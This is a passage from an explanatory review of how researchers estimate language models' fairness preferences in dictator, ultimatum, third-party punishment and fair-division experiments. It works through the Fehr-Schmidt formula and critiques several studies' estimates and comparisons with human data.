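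A similar spread can therefore have different causes. For each of five decisions, Wang and colleagues divided the standard deviation of answers by the range of possible answers. The average was 0.231 for people, 0.218 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3. The human figure mostly reflects differences between people, while Llama's comes from random draws by one program, so their similarity doesn't show that Llama reproduces human diversity.

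Repeating a single prompt shows only how a model responds to that prompt, so researchers also have to vary the situation. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) drew 500 scenarios for each of three games, then ran 100 of them ten times each and the other 400 once. The repeated runs show how random the choices are, and the varied scenarios show whether the same priorities explain choices under different payoffs.

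No design can make the payoffs real for a model. A prompt can describe a payment rule, but Wang and colleagues found that including the usual one made no substantial difference to how consistent the models' choices were. They recommend including it anyway, to keep the task close to the human version. A β estimated from hypothetical choices can still help predict how the model will divide money that belongs to someone else.

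### From one answer to a coefficient

The simplest inferences need no statistics, only the two thresholds that follow from the two-player Fehr-Schmidt formula. To derive the one for dictators, let the pot be 1, and let a dictator give away a share p of at most half. The dictator keeps 1 − p and is ahead by 1 − 2p, so utility is

(1 − p) − β(1 − 2p) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)p

Utility is a straight line in p with slope 2β − 1 until p reaches 1/2. Beyond that point the dictator is behind and the slope becomes −(1 + 2α), which is negative for anyone who does not like being behind. If β is above 1/2, utility rises until p reaches 1/2, so the best choice is an even split. If β is below 1/2, utility falls from the start, so the dictator gives nothing. If β is exactly 1/2, every gift from nothing to half is equally good.

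A dictator's choice therefore shows only whether β is above or below 1/2. Someone with a β of 0.51 and someone with a β of 0.95 both split evenly.

The ultimatum game says more about α, because the point at which a responder starts accepting can lie anywhere below half. A responder who accepts a share s below half gets s and is behind by 1 − 2s, while rejecting gives a utility of zero. The lowest acceptable share is the one at which these are equal:

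s − α(1 − 2s) = 0, so α = s/(1 − 2s)

A lowest accepted share of 0.25 gives α = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The value of α rises from 0.33 at a share of 0.2 to 0.75 at 0.3, 2 at 0.4 and 4.5 at 0.45, so near an even split a small error in the threshold becomes a large error in α. The gaps between offers also limit precision. A model that rejects 2 dollars out of 10 and accepts 3 has an α between 0.33 and 0.75.

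Coarse offers can even make estimates show envy where there is none. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Gemma-7B respond to whole-dollar offers from pots of 2 to 10 dollars. It accepted practically every positive offer, as a responder with an α of 0 would, yet they estimated an α of 0.454. The smallest positive offer from a 4-dollar pot is a quarter of the pot, and treating that share as the acceptance threshold gives an α of 0.5. The estimate is better read as an upper limit set by the small pots. In Wang and colleagues' version, GPT-4o also accepted any offer of at least 1 dollar, but the pot was 100 dollars, which gives an α of about 0.01.

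Corazzini and colleagues also inferred a β of 0.542 from the model's average offer as a proposer. This estimate is even less reliable, because proposers may be generous to avoid rejection. In Fehr and Schmidt's analysis, a proposer with a β below 1/2 who knows the smallest offer the responder will accept offers exactly that amount.

### Fitting a random-utility model

Real answers vary from one run to the next, and the formula above predicts no variation except in ties. Cook and colleagues therefore fitted a random-utility model to the dictator offers. With the usual meaning of α and β, the utility of offering a share p is

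v(p) = (1 − p) − β · max(1 − 2p, 0) − α · max(2p − 1, 0)

and the probability of choosing it is

P(p) = exp(v(p)/λ) / Σ exp(v(q)/λ)

The sum runs over all allowed offers q, which here are the tenths from 0 to 1. λ sets the amount of noise. When λ is close to zero, the best offer is almost certain to be chosen, and when it is very large, all offers are about equally likely. A computer searches for the α, β and λ that make the observed answers most probable.

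Suppose only three offers are possible and β = 0.6, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1.

| Offer | Utility v | v/λ | exp(v/λ) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 | 4 | 54.6 | 26.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 148.4 | 73.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.2% |

The even split is the best choice, but giving nothing is only slightly worse and still happens in about a quarter of the answers.

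The paper uses α for the weight on having more and β for the weight on having less, the reverse of Fehr and Schmidt's labels. Its table gives natural logarithms, so the entry of 0.84 for Mistral Small 3.2 means a guilt coefficient of 2.3, and a negative entry means a coefficient between 0 and 1. A logarithm cannot represent a coefficient of zero or less, although many human estimates of α are in that range.

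The reversed labels seem to have affected the paper's comparison with people. Its human benchmark for α is −0.86, or 0.42 without the logarithm, which is close to the average *envy* coefficient in Nunnari and Pozzi's July draft. Cook and colleagues therefore appear to have compared the models' guilt coefficients with people's envy coefficients.

### What the estimator cannot determine

A bigger problem is that dictator offers cannot determine α, β and λ separately. Utility is linear in the offer on each side of the even split, with slope 2β − 1 below half and −(1 + 2α) above. The probabilities therefore depend only on (2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ. In the example these are 2 and 20, but β = 0.7, α = 1.5 and λ = 0.2 also give 2 and 20, and so do β = 0.9, α = 3.5 and λ = 0.4. All three sets predict the same probability for every offer, so no number of answers could distinguish them. Changing the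 size of the pot doesn't help, because the formula uses shares.

This undermines the paper's conclusion that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are. For Mistral Small 3.2, the published coefficients are 2.3 for guilt and 1.7 for envy, with a λ of 0.29. The same answers would be fitted equally well by guilt and envy coefficients of 0.91 and 0.01 with a λ of 0.067, or 4.2 and 4.1 with a λ of 0.6. The estimator as the paper states it does not determine which set is right, so the published values must depend on something besides the answers, perhaps the starting point of the computer's search. The answers do support the weaker conclusion that the guilt coefficient, β, is above 1/2, which is the most that a dictator's choices could have shown if they contained no noise.

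Abels and colleagues point out that multiplying every weight in a utility function by the same number has no effect on choices if the noise grows in proportion, so they make their weights add up to 1. Cook and colleagues instead fix the weight on own money at 1. This would normally be enough, but it fails here because every dollar given away costs the giver exactly one dollar, so own money and the gap always change together.

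Even if λ were known, α would remain uncertain, because models rarely offer more than half, and only those offers leave them with less than the other player. In the three-offer example, the predicted share of 0.8 offers is 3.5 percent if α is 0, 0.2 percent if α is 0.5, and 0.01 percent if α is 1. A hundred answers with no such offer are some evidence against 0 but cannot distinguish 0.5 from 1 or from 10. If λ is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the predicted share is only 0.2 percent even when α is 0, and the evidence against 0 disappears. Any exact estimate of α from these data depends mostly on the assumed shape of the noise.

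Answers that never vary are also hard to interpret. Gemma 3 offered nothing every time in the basic game, and Cook and colleagues could not estimate its β because any value below 1/2 fits perfectly as λ approaches zero. They surmised that its dislike of inequality is quite low, but a β of 0.45 would produce the same answers. Similarly, if a model always splits evenly, as GPT-4o did for Wang and colleagues, we can infer only that its β is above 1/2.

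A language model that always offers 40 percent would get a misleading estimate, because no choice of parameters makes 40 percent the most likely offer. At best, the fitted formula gives that offer a probability of about a quarter and attributes the rest of the language model's consistency to chance. Cook and colleagues remark that the Fehr-Schmidt model is flexible enough to rationalise essentially any behaviour in this game. Obtaining coefficients is therefore not evidence that the formula describes a language model well. Comparing predicted and observed offers would be a better test.

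The meaning of λ also differs between people and models. In data pooled across people, λ partly reflects differences between them, while in a model it depends on the temperature setting. If the amount is a single token and the model writes no reasoning first, halving the temperature doubles the log odds between any two amounts, which halves λ. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different amounts of noise only because they used different temperatures.

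### Varying the price of giving

Varying the cost of giving solves much of this problem. Suppose each dollar the chooser gives up brings the other person k dollars. While the chooser stays ahead, the gap shrinks by 1 + k dollars, so giving is worthwhile if β exceeds 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 1/2 in the ordinary dictator game, where k is 1, but 1/4 when k is 3 and 3/4 when k is 1/3. A model that gives when k is 3 and keeps everything when k is 1 has a β between 1/4 and 1/2.

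Using two prices also makes it possible to distinguish β from noise. The three sets of parameters that predicted identical offers at k = 1 make different predictions at k = 3, where the benefit of giving up a dollar, divided by λ, is 14 for the first set, 9 for the second and 6.5 for the third.

Budget-line experiments apply this idea systematically. In each of Wang and colleagues' 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between itself and another player, and the exchange rates between points and money changed from round to round. If a point is worth 1 dollar to the model and 3 dollars to the other player, equal payoffs require giving 25 points, while the highest total requires giving all 100. If a point is worth only a third of a dollar to the other player, equal payoffs require giving 75 points, and the highest total requires giving none. So when points are worth less to the other player,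 a model equalizing payoffs gives more and a model maximizing the total gives less. A game with a single exchange rate cannot show this difference.

The usual formula for such data is the constant-elasticity utility function:

U = [a · xʳ + (1 − a) · yʳ]^(1/r)

Here x is the chooser's payoff, y is the other person's, and a is the weight on the chooser's own payoff. The parameter r, which is at most 1, describes how willing the chooser is to give up equality for a higher total. At r = 1 only the weighted total matters, and as r becomes very negative, only the lower payoff matters. Unlike the linear Fehr-Schmidt formula, this one can make a gift of 30 percent the best choice.

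Researchers can also use budget lines to check whether any stable preference could explain the choices. Two choices conflict if someone picks A when B was affordable, and elsewhere picks B when A would have been cheaper. Wang and colleagues measured consistency with the critical cost efficiency index, which is based on how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove all such conflicts. A score of 0.95 means shrinking them by 5 percent. Their four models averaged between 0.968 and 0.999 on division tasks, compared with averages of 0.860 to 0.967 in human studies.

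A perfect score of 1 shows that some utility function fits the model's choices, but it doesn't show that the model weighed the payoffs. A model that gives away 50 of its 100 points in every round, regardless of the exchange rate, scores 1, and so does a model that always keeps everything.

### Measuring each side of equality

The Equality Equivalence Test measures attitudes towards richer and poorer people separately, without assuming a particular formula. In *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach*, Kerschbamer (2015) based the test on a few assumptions, mainly that people want more money for themselves and that whether they wish another person well or ill depends only on which of the two has more. The test has two price lists, typically with five rows each.

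For example, in every row of the first list the chooser can take an even split of 10 dollars each. The alternative gives the other person 14 dollars and the chooser 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12, depending on the row. A selfish chooser switches to the alternative at around 10. Someone who still chooses the even split when the alternative would give them 11 dollars gives up a dollar to avoid getting less than the other person. If they accept the alternative at 12, their α in the Fehr-Schmidt formula is between 1/3 and 1. In the second list, the alternative gives the other person 6 dollars, and the row where the chooser switches gives a range for β in the same way.

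As in other individual choices, retaliation plays no part. Because the total is not fixed, the test can also separate inequity aversion from maximin with only two people. A person with maximin preferences cares about the worse-off, so they give up money to help someone poorer but have no reason to pay to reduce a richer person's payoff.

Combining the two lists gives nine types. *Acceptance or rejection of welfare migration*, an experiment that used the test to help explain people's votes, names all nine.

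| | Wants less for a poorer person | Indifferent to a poorer person | Wants more for a poorer person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wants less for a richer person** | spiteful | envious | inequality averse |
| **Indifferent to a richer person** | kick-down | selfish | maximin |
| **Wants more for a richer person** | equality averse | kiss-up | altruistic |

The switching rows also show how strong each attitude is. When Kerschbamer gave the test to people, less than a quarter of them fitted any form of inequality aversion. Altruism and maximin were the most common types apart from selfishness, which agrees with the low envy coefficients that Nunnari and Pozzi found for individual choices. In *How to elicit distributional preferences*, Krawczyk and Le Lec (2021) modified the test to check whether concern for the other person depends only on who is ahead, and found that it generally does. They studied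 people, so researchers should repeat the check on models. Because the even split appears in every row, a model that simply tends to pick equal numbers would look inequality averse.

Social value orientation tasks come from psychology and summarise how much someone cares about another person's payoff relative to their own. The best-known version, the slider measure that Ryan Murphy, Kurt Ackermann and Michel Handgraaf published in 2011, has six basic questions with nine options each. In one, the chooser always gets 85 and gives the other person anything from 15 to 85. Choosing 15 gains the chooser nothing, so it reflects malice or a wish to be ahead. Keeping the whole pot in a dictator game could reflect either of these motives or just a desire for the money.

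The score is the angle whose tangent is (the other person's average payoff − 50) / (the chooser's average payoff − 50). It is near zero for a selfish chooser, higher for a generous one and negative for a competitive one. But people who want equality and people who want the highest total get similar angles, so the measure includes nine further questions to distinguish them. The angle also averages the chooser's attitudes towards richer and poorer people, which Kerschbamer's test measures separately.

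Abels and colleagues combined tasks of all these kinds in a battery of fifteen instruments, some of which concern the environment, and fitted one utility function to all the answers. Leaving out the environment, and measuring utility in money, its social part is

(1 − a) · x + a · y − ρ · |x − y|

where a is altruism, the weight on the other person's payoff, and ρ is the dislike of gaps in either direction. In Fehr-Schmidt terms, β = ρ + a and α = ρ − a. The human averages for individual choices, 0.31 for β and 0.12 for α, therefore correspond to a ρ of about 0.22 and an a of about 0.10. Someone can have a β well above their α without any special sensitivity to being ahead, because altruism raises one coefficient and lowers the other.

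Their choice rule also allows for lapses, in which the model picks an option at random regardless of the payoffs. Without this allowance, a few absurd answers would raise the estimated noise for every choice. In the three-offer example, the formula gives the offer of 0.8 a probability of 0.2 percent. A lapse rate of 3 percent raises that to 1.2 percent and barely changes the other two probabilities.

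The model answers all the rows of a price list in one reply, but the fit treats them as separate pieces of evidence. It therefore overstates the evidence from a model that picks one switching row and fills in the rest to match. The battery also cannot measure a model's preferences about inequality among other people or about their rank, because none of the social tasks has more than one recipient.

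## Do models share money, and do they reject or punish unfair splits?

Most of the models tested in 2025 gave away close to half of a sum that the prompt described as theirs. Some also accepted offers that many people would reject, and others paid to punish a stranger for splitting 30 points 16 to 14. These results seem inconsistent, partly because different studies tested different models. But even within a single model, the punishment is hard to explain by inequity aversion.

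### How much do models give away?

Cook and colleagues ran the dictator game on ten models and collected 120 answers from each. The table shows the average share each model gave away in the two versions where it was a player. In one, it split the pot with the user, and in the other, it was "Player A" and split the pot with Player B. The averages come from the researchers' regressions and apply to answers without a written rationale. The last two columns convert the published logarithms into ordinary coefficients and use the usual labels.

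| Model | Gift to the user | Gift as Player A | Guilt (β) | Envy (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | no estimate | no estimate |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 2% | 0.17 | 3.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 45% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 49% | 49% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 16% | 44% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29% | 51% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| OLMo 2 | 51% | 54% | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Phi 4 | 54% | 45% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
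| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36% | 44% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34% | 47% | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Eight of the ten models gave between 44 and 54 percent as Player A, but only four gave that much to the user, so whether most models split evenly depends on the version of the game. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference. On average, the ten models were somewhat more generous than people, who gave about 28 percent. The models gave 33 percent to the user and 38 percent as Player A.

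Gemma 3 explained its offers of zero as rational self-interest, but also described them as a bet that the other player would accept a minimal amount. Its selfish answers, like Phi 4's generous ones, were therefore partly due to confusion with the ultimatum game. Llama 4 Maverick mostly offered either nothing or half, so its average of 20 percent probably means about two in five answers were even splits. Scout, a smaller model from the same family, split evenly far more often. Cook and colleagues take this as a sign that size matters, but with only one pair of models, we can't tell whether size or some difference in training is responsible.

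The difference between models and people looks much larger in the coefficients than in the gifts. Cook and colleagues' benchmarks are little help, because they appear to compare the models' guilt with people's envy. The 0.49 they use for human envy also matches neither average in the draft they cite, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022). The means for individual choices in Nunnari and Pozzi's later version, 0.31 for guilt and 0.12 for envy, are a better comparison. Eight of the nine estimated models have guilt coefficients about five to twelve times the human mean, and Maverick's is about half the human mean. All nine have envy coefficients at least nine times the human mean.

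Correcting the comparison therefore appears to strengthen the paper's conclusion, but the coefficients are too unreliable to support it. They cannot be estimated separately from the noise using dictator offers, and they also depend on the version of the game. For example, the coefficients for Mistral Small 3.1 predict an average offer of 43 percent, which is close to what the model gave as Player A but far from the 16 percent it gave the user.

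Taken literally, the guilt coefficients imply that some models would throw away money without helping anyone. Suppose Phi 4, with a guilt coefficient of 1.5, can choose between 10 dollars for itself with 5 for someone else, and 5 dollars each. The first option has a utility of 10 − 1.5 × 5 = 2.5 and the second a utility of 5, so Phi 4 should choose the second. All eight models with a coefficient above 1 should do the same. The dictator game contains no such option, but adding one would be a simple way to test the estimates. It is safer to conclude that most of these models behave as if β were above 1/2, at least when they play as Player A.

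Wang and colleagues compared models' gifts in the dictator game with human data, without estimating any coefficients. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 7B all gave more than people did, and GPT-4o always split evenly. Llama 3.1 8B did not differ significantly from people. As proposers in the ultimatum game, only Qwen offered more than people did. This pattern makes sense if the models have a habit of splitting evenly. People give less when the recipient cannot reject the split, so a model that offers half in both games exceeds human giving mainly in the dictator game.

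*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found agents less generous than people, in contrast to studies that find models more generous. It fitted a formula to decisions that pairs of players made under risk. People gave their partner's payoff an average weight of 0.34, while agents running on Llama 3.3 70B gave it 0.21. The agents had personas with different attitudes to risk, and the weight was 0.31 when both had a risk-taking persona but 0.00 when a risk-taker was paired with a neutral persona. The 0.21 average therefore depends on the mix of personas as well as on the model.

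The evidence on newer models comes mostly from games with a strategic element. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent of the money in the ultimatum game, around the human average of 40 percent, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. The models differed even more in games where players choose whether to cooperate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time, and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 percent. But GPT-5 Nano is a small model and Opus 4.6 a large one, so the contrast reflects size as well as the company that trained them. A model may also make a low ultimatum offer because it expects the responder to accept, rather than because it cares less about the other player.

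Even splits still occur in the latest models. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra split points 5:5 from the first round. But that experiment was designed to detect favoritism between groups, so it is weak evidence of how much of its own money a model would give up. A plain dictator game on these models, with several prices of giving, would be more informative.

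### Do models turn down low offers?

In the ultimatum game, Wang and colleagues asked each model for the smallest share of 100 dollars it would accept. The answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were all lower than people's, but DeepSeek-V3's were not. GPT-4o's answer was always 1 dollar, so it would accept a split that left the proposer with 99 rather than reject it.

This result is hard to reconcile with the envy coefficients in the table above, which run from 1.1 to 3.3. A responder with coefficients in that range would reject every offer below 34 to 43 percent of the pot. The two studies tested different models, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Wang and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they observed the models' lowest acceptable offers directly, while Cook and colleagues inferred envy from a game in which their models rarely chose to end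 up with less than the other player.

Corazzini and colleagues found similar tolerance in Gemma-7B, an older and much smaller model than Gemma 3. When the prompts gave the players genders, its average offers as proposer were between 46 and 48 percent of the pot. For the games without genders, the researchers estimated the model's envy at 0.454 and its guilt at 0.542. They concluded that it reverses the usual human pattern, in which envy is stronger than guilt.

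The comparison with people is the weakest part of this conclusion. Corazzini and colleagues cited Fehr and Schmidt for a human benchmark of 0.6 to 1.0 for envy and 0.2 to 0.3 for guilt. Fehr and Schmidt did choose coefficients that average 0.85 for envy and 0.315 for guilt, but they assumed that guilt does not exceed envy. Guilt exceeds envy in most of the pairs of estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi collected, so a model with more guilt than envy is not unusual.

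Gemma-7B probably shows less envy than people do in this game, since its envy estimate is an upper limit and is still below the human mean of 0.63 for strategic games. Its level of guilt is less certain, because Corazzini and colleagues did not run a dictator game to separate generosity from fear of rejection.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the models' answers could pass for human ones. They repeatedly drew one answer from a model and one from people, and compared how likely each was under the distribution of human answers. A model passed if its answer was at least as likely as the human one in more than half of the draws. GPT-4o passed in every game, including as a responder. The test is lenient, because a model that always gives the most common human answer wins or ties every comparison, even if most people answer differently. GPT-4o could therefore pass while accepting significantly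 less than people do on average.

A model's willingness to reject also depends on the emotional state the prompt puts it in. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) presented models with unfair offers, from 1 dollar up to just under half the pot, and asked them to answer with one word, accept or reject. Most models rejected more often in a sad or disgusted condition than in a neutral one, as people do. A Fehr-Schmidt estimate from the sad condition would therefore show more envy than one from the neutral condition, even though the payoffs were the same.

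### Do models pay to punish unfairness?

A responder who rejects an offer is defending their own share, whereas in third-party punishment an observer pays to punish someone who treated another person unfairly. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with four models as observers: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran 1,017 agents on each model and gave each agent one human participant's age, gender and questionnaire scores for traits such as sensitivity to injustice. Because the 4,068 agents come from only four models, the study's tiny p-values mostly reflect how often the researchers repeated the questions.

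In each round, two players had earned 30 points together, and Player 1 decided how to split them. The split was 15:15, 16:14, 17:13, 18:12, 19:11 or 20:10, with Player 1's share first. The observer had 10 points and could pay to reduce Player 1's earnings to zero, at a cost that varied from 0 to 9 points across rounds. Player 2 kept the same amount either way. Each participant saw all 60 combinations of split and cost, with new players in every round. Participants also rated their emotions on two numerical scales, once after seeing the split and once after deciding whether to pay.

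People punished more often as the split became more unequal, and less often as punishment became more expensive. Raising the cost by about 3 points cut the odds that they would punish by more than half, even though a point was worth only 0.01 yuan and the most expensive punishment cost about one US cent.

The models reacted mainly to whether the split was equal. Their rate of punishment rose sharply between 15:15 and 16:14, then stayed about the same up to 20:10. The cost of punishing generally affected their decisions less than it affected people's, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. Liu and colleagues also trained a program to predict each decision and measured how much each piece of information contributed. Cost accounted for 31 percent of the prediction for people and 11 to 28 percent for the models. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through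 a problem in writing before they answer, were more sensitive to cost than the other two.

All four models punished much more often than people did. The study reports odds ratios, relative to people, of 11.7 for o3-mini, 34.8 for GPT-3.5 and 44.9 for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished in 30 percent of cases, for example, these ratios would mean that o3-mini punished in 83 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 95 percent.

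The printed coefficient and odds ratio for DeepSeek-V3 are inconsistent. In this type of regression, the odds ratio is the number e raised to the power of the coefficient, and the figures for the other three models match this up to rounding. DeepSeek-V3's coefficient of 18.33 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 91 million, but the printed ratio is 8.4, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 2.1. The ratio is probably the misprint, because the coefficient lies in the middle of its own confidence interval (17.61 to 19.04) and regressions produce such extreme values when one group does the same thing in almost every case. The 8.4 may have lost its exponent, since 84 million would be close. With either figure, DeepSeek-V3 punished more than people did, but the 8.4 is not reliable evidence that it was the mildest of the four models.

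Part of the gap between models and people comes from the questions about emotion, which the researchers left out in a second experiment. Asking the questions roughly doubled the odds of punishment for people and for o3-mini, but multiplied the odds by about 5 for DeepSeek-R1, 11 for DeepSeek-V3 and 170 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 punished more than people in the main experiment, and the extra effect of the questions on GPT-3.5, compared with their effect on people, is larger than that entire gap. The two figures come from different regressions and human samples, so one cannot simply be subtracted from the other. But models in the main experiment described their reaction to unfairness before punishing, and they might punish less in a task that never asks for it.

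Liu and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that models use something like emotion to make decisions, and that models are developing as children do, from following rigid rules to weighing costs. The data don't establish the first claim, because once a model has written that it feels strongly negative about a split, punishment is the more consistent continuation of the text, whether or not an emotion-like state is involved. The second claim rests on four models from two companies, too few to establish a trend.

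Later studies looked at punishment in public-goods games. Each player decides how many points to put into a common pot, which grows and is then divided equally, and players can spend points to reduce someone else's. Among people, this option usually helps to sustain contributions. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested eleven models, and the median model punished in 97 percent of runs. Because each run has many chances to punish, the amount of punishment is more informative. The median was 2.5 points per agent per round. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never punished anyone.

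Models also often punish the wrong players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that models tended to punish players more for contributing more, although the 32B model it tested tended to do the opposite. Some people also punish generous contributors, often in retaliation for punishment they have received. Retaliation cannot explain the models' behaviour, because the pattern was already present in the first round. Inequity aversion cannot explain it either, because everyone gets the same amount from the pot, so a player who put in more ends up with less. Paying to punish someone who contributed more than oneself therefore takes money from a poorer player and widens the gap.

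In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed which rules to adopt in three environments. In 30 runs, they never proposed that members pay to punish each other. They proposed many penalties, but always ones that the system or an overseer would impose. This suggests that models in other experiments pay to punish partly because the experiment lists it as an option. However, the studies used different models, and a proper test would vary only whether the prompt mentions the option.

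### Can one set of coefficients describe all of this?

Generous giving is compatible with a low rejection threshold. A player who dislikes being ahead (β = 0.6) but hardly minds being behind (α = 0.01) splits evenly as a dictator and accepts an offer of 1 dollar out of 100, as GPT-4o did. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out this combination by assumption, but their formula allows it.

Third-party punishment does not fit. In the game that Liu and colleagues used, suppose Player 2 has b points and punishment costs c. If the observer does nothing, they have 10 points and the other two have 30 between them. The observer is then behind by 10 points in total under all six splits, which gives a utility of 10 − 5α. If the observer punishes, they have 10 − c points, are further behind Player 2 and are ahead of Player 1, who has nothing. Their utility becomes

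(10 − c) − (α/2)(b − 10 + c) − (β/2)(10 − c)

Punishing is therefore better only if

(α/2)(20 − b − c) > c + (β/2)(10 − c)

At a split of 16:14, b is 14, and the left side is zero or negative when punishment costs 6 points or more. In that case, no one with non-negative coefficients would punish, however envious they were. At a cost of 5 points and with β = 0.5, the observer would need an α above 12.5. Someone with that α would reject any offer below 48 percent as a responder in the ultimatum game. GPT-4o's coefficients are far from these values. An observer with GPT-4o's coefficients would not punish a split as unequal as 20:10, even if punishment were free.

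The formula also fails to explain the jump between 15:15 and 16:14. Both players are ahead of the observer in either split, and moving one point from Player 2 to Player 1 raises the left side by only α/2. An observer who is eager to punish 16:14 should therefore be almost as eager to punish 15:15.

An observer who cares about the other two players' payoffs has even less reason to punish. At 16:14, punishment widens the gap between them from 2 points to 14, and at 20:10 it leaves the gap at 10. It also leaves Player 1 with nothing, which lowers both the total and the lowest payoff. Equality, efficiency and maximin therefore all count against punishment. An observer who punishes must be reacting to what Player 1 did, and this is also true of the people in the experiment. Punishment in this game measures how strictly someone enforces a norm of fairness, and it should not be used to estimate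 their distributional preferences.

Only DeepSeek-V3, in the same March 2025 version, appears in both studies. It gave more than people did in Wang and colleagues' dictator game and, as an observer, punished far more than people did. But it was also the only model that did not accept lower offers than people did, so no model in these two studies has been shown to give more, accept lower offers and punish more than people. The settings also differed. Wang and colleagues used no personas, set a lower temperature and did not ask about emotions.

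If a model did share its own money, accept bad deals and step in when a stranger got too little, one explanation would be that it objects to unfairness towards others but not towards itself. Training a model to be considerate could plausibly produce this pattern. But an observer who cared about Player 2 should punish a 20:10 split more readily than a 16:14 split, and the models treated the two almost the same.

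It seems more likely that models apply a separate rule in each situation: split evenly when dividing, take the money when the alternative is nothing, and punish anyone who breaks the rule of equal shares. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar for punishment. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) offers some support from a different kind of test, in which models reasoned about how communities respond to norm violations. The models treated punishment as an automatic response to a violation, whereas people's willingness to punish depends on what they think others do and expect. The models also predicted harsher reactions than communities show.

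Two changes to the observer's task could help decide between these explanations. The first is to let the observer spend the same number of points on compensating Player 2 instead of punishing. A model that cares about the victim should usually prefer to compensate, while a model that follows a rule about punishing violations should keep punishing. The second is to also put the same model in the responder's position with matching amounts, so that it can spend 1 point to take 16 from someone who treated either it or a stranger unfairly. If it punishes only on the stranger's behalf, the difference is due to who was treated unfairly, not to the cost of punishing.

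## What do models aim at when they divide things among other people?

In the dictator and ultimatum games, the model divides money that is partly its own. When it divides things only among other people, it has no stake, so neither selfishness nor fear of rejection can explain the result. Hosseini and Khanna asked models to divide indivisible goods among several people, much as an estate is divided among heirs. The model gives each good to one person or throws it away, and each person's payoff is the sum of the values they place on the goods they receive.

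Dividing indivisible goods is much harder than splitting money. An even split of 10 dollars is obvious, and it is equal, envy-free and best for the worst-off. With indivisible goods, the planner has to search for an allocation that meets even one of these standards.

### One problem, four answers

The earlier example, with possible payoffs of (35, 35), (45, 65) and (80, 40), has two people and three goods, A, B and C. Person 1 values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25.

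| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Thrown away | Payoffs | Total | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | (45, 40) | 85 | envy-free |
| C | A | B | (35, 35) | 70 | equitable |
| A | B and C | nothing | (45, 65) | 110 | maximin |
| A and C | B | nothing | (80, 40) | 120 | highest total |

In the first row, person 1 gets A and person 2 gets B. Neither wants to swap, because person 1 values A at 45 and B at 20, while person 2 values B at 40 and A at 35. Good C has to be discarded, because giving it to either person would make the other envious. The equitable allocation is wasteful, since both people do better under the maximin allocation. Starting from the maximin allocation, moving C from person 2 to person 1 raises the total from 110 to 120, because person 1 values C more, but lowers the smaller payoff from 45 to 40.

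There are 27 ways to hand out or discard three goods between two people, and only one of them gives both people the same positive payoff. (Throwing everything away is also perfectly equal and free of envy, so nobody could use either standard alone.)

### What people and models propose

The human answers come from a questionnaire study that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe published in 2007. Its ten problems involve two or three recipients and three to six goods, and three also include money. Hosseini and Khanna gave the same problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, and collected 100 answers per problem from each. They asked each model for the allocation it considered fairest and told it that there were no correct or incorrect answers. They then used a second prompt to have the model put its chosen allocation in a fixed format.

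The largest difference between people and models concerns equality, and one problem with four goods and three people shows it well.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's values | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Person 2's values | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Person 3's values | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

These were the four most common human answers, with the models that favored each.

| Payoffs | Standards met | People | Models |
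|---|---|---|---|
| (45, 45, 45) | perfectly equal | 32.6% | GPT-4o once in 100 answers, the others never |
| (48, 60, 52) | envy-free and maximin | 28.1% | most common answer of Claude (57%) and GPT-4o (43%) |
| (48, 40, 52) | envy-free | 18.4% | most common answer of Gemini (29%) |
| (48, 20, 97) | highest total | 7.9% | most common answer of Llama (69%) |

Hosseini and Khanna read such results as a lack of alignment with human preferences. That description is accurate, but the people's answers are not obviously better. The third of respondents who chose (45, 45, 45) left all three recipients with less than they would get under (48, 60, 52) in order to make them equal. Llama's preferred allocation is much harder to defend, because compared with (48, 60, 52) it raises the total by 5 and takes 40 away from person 2.

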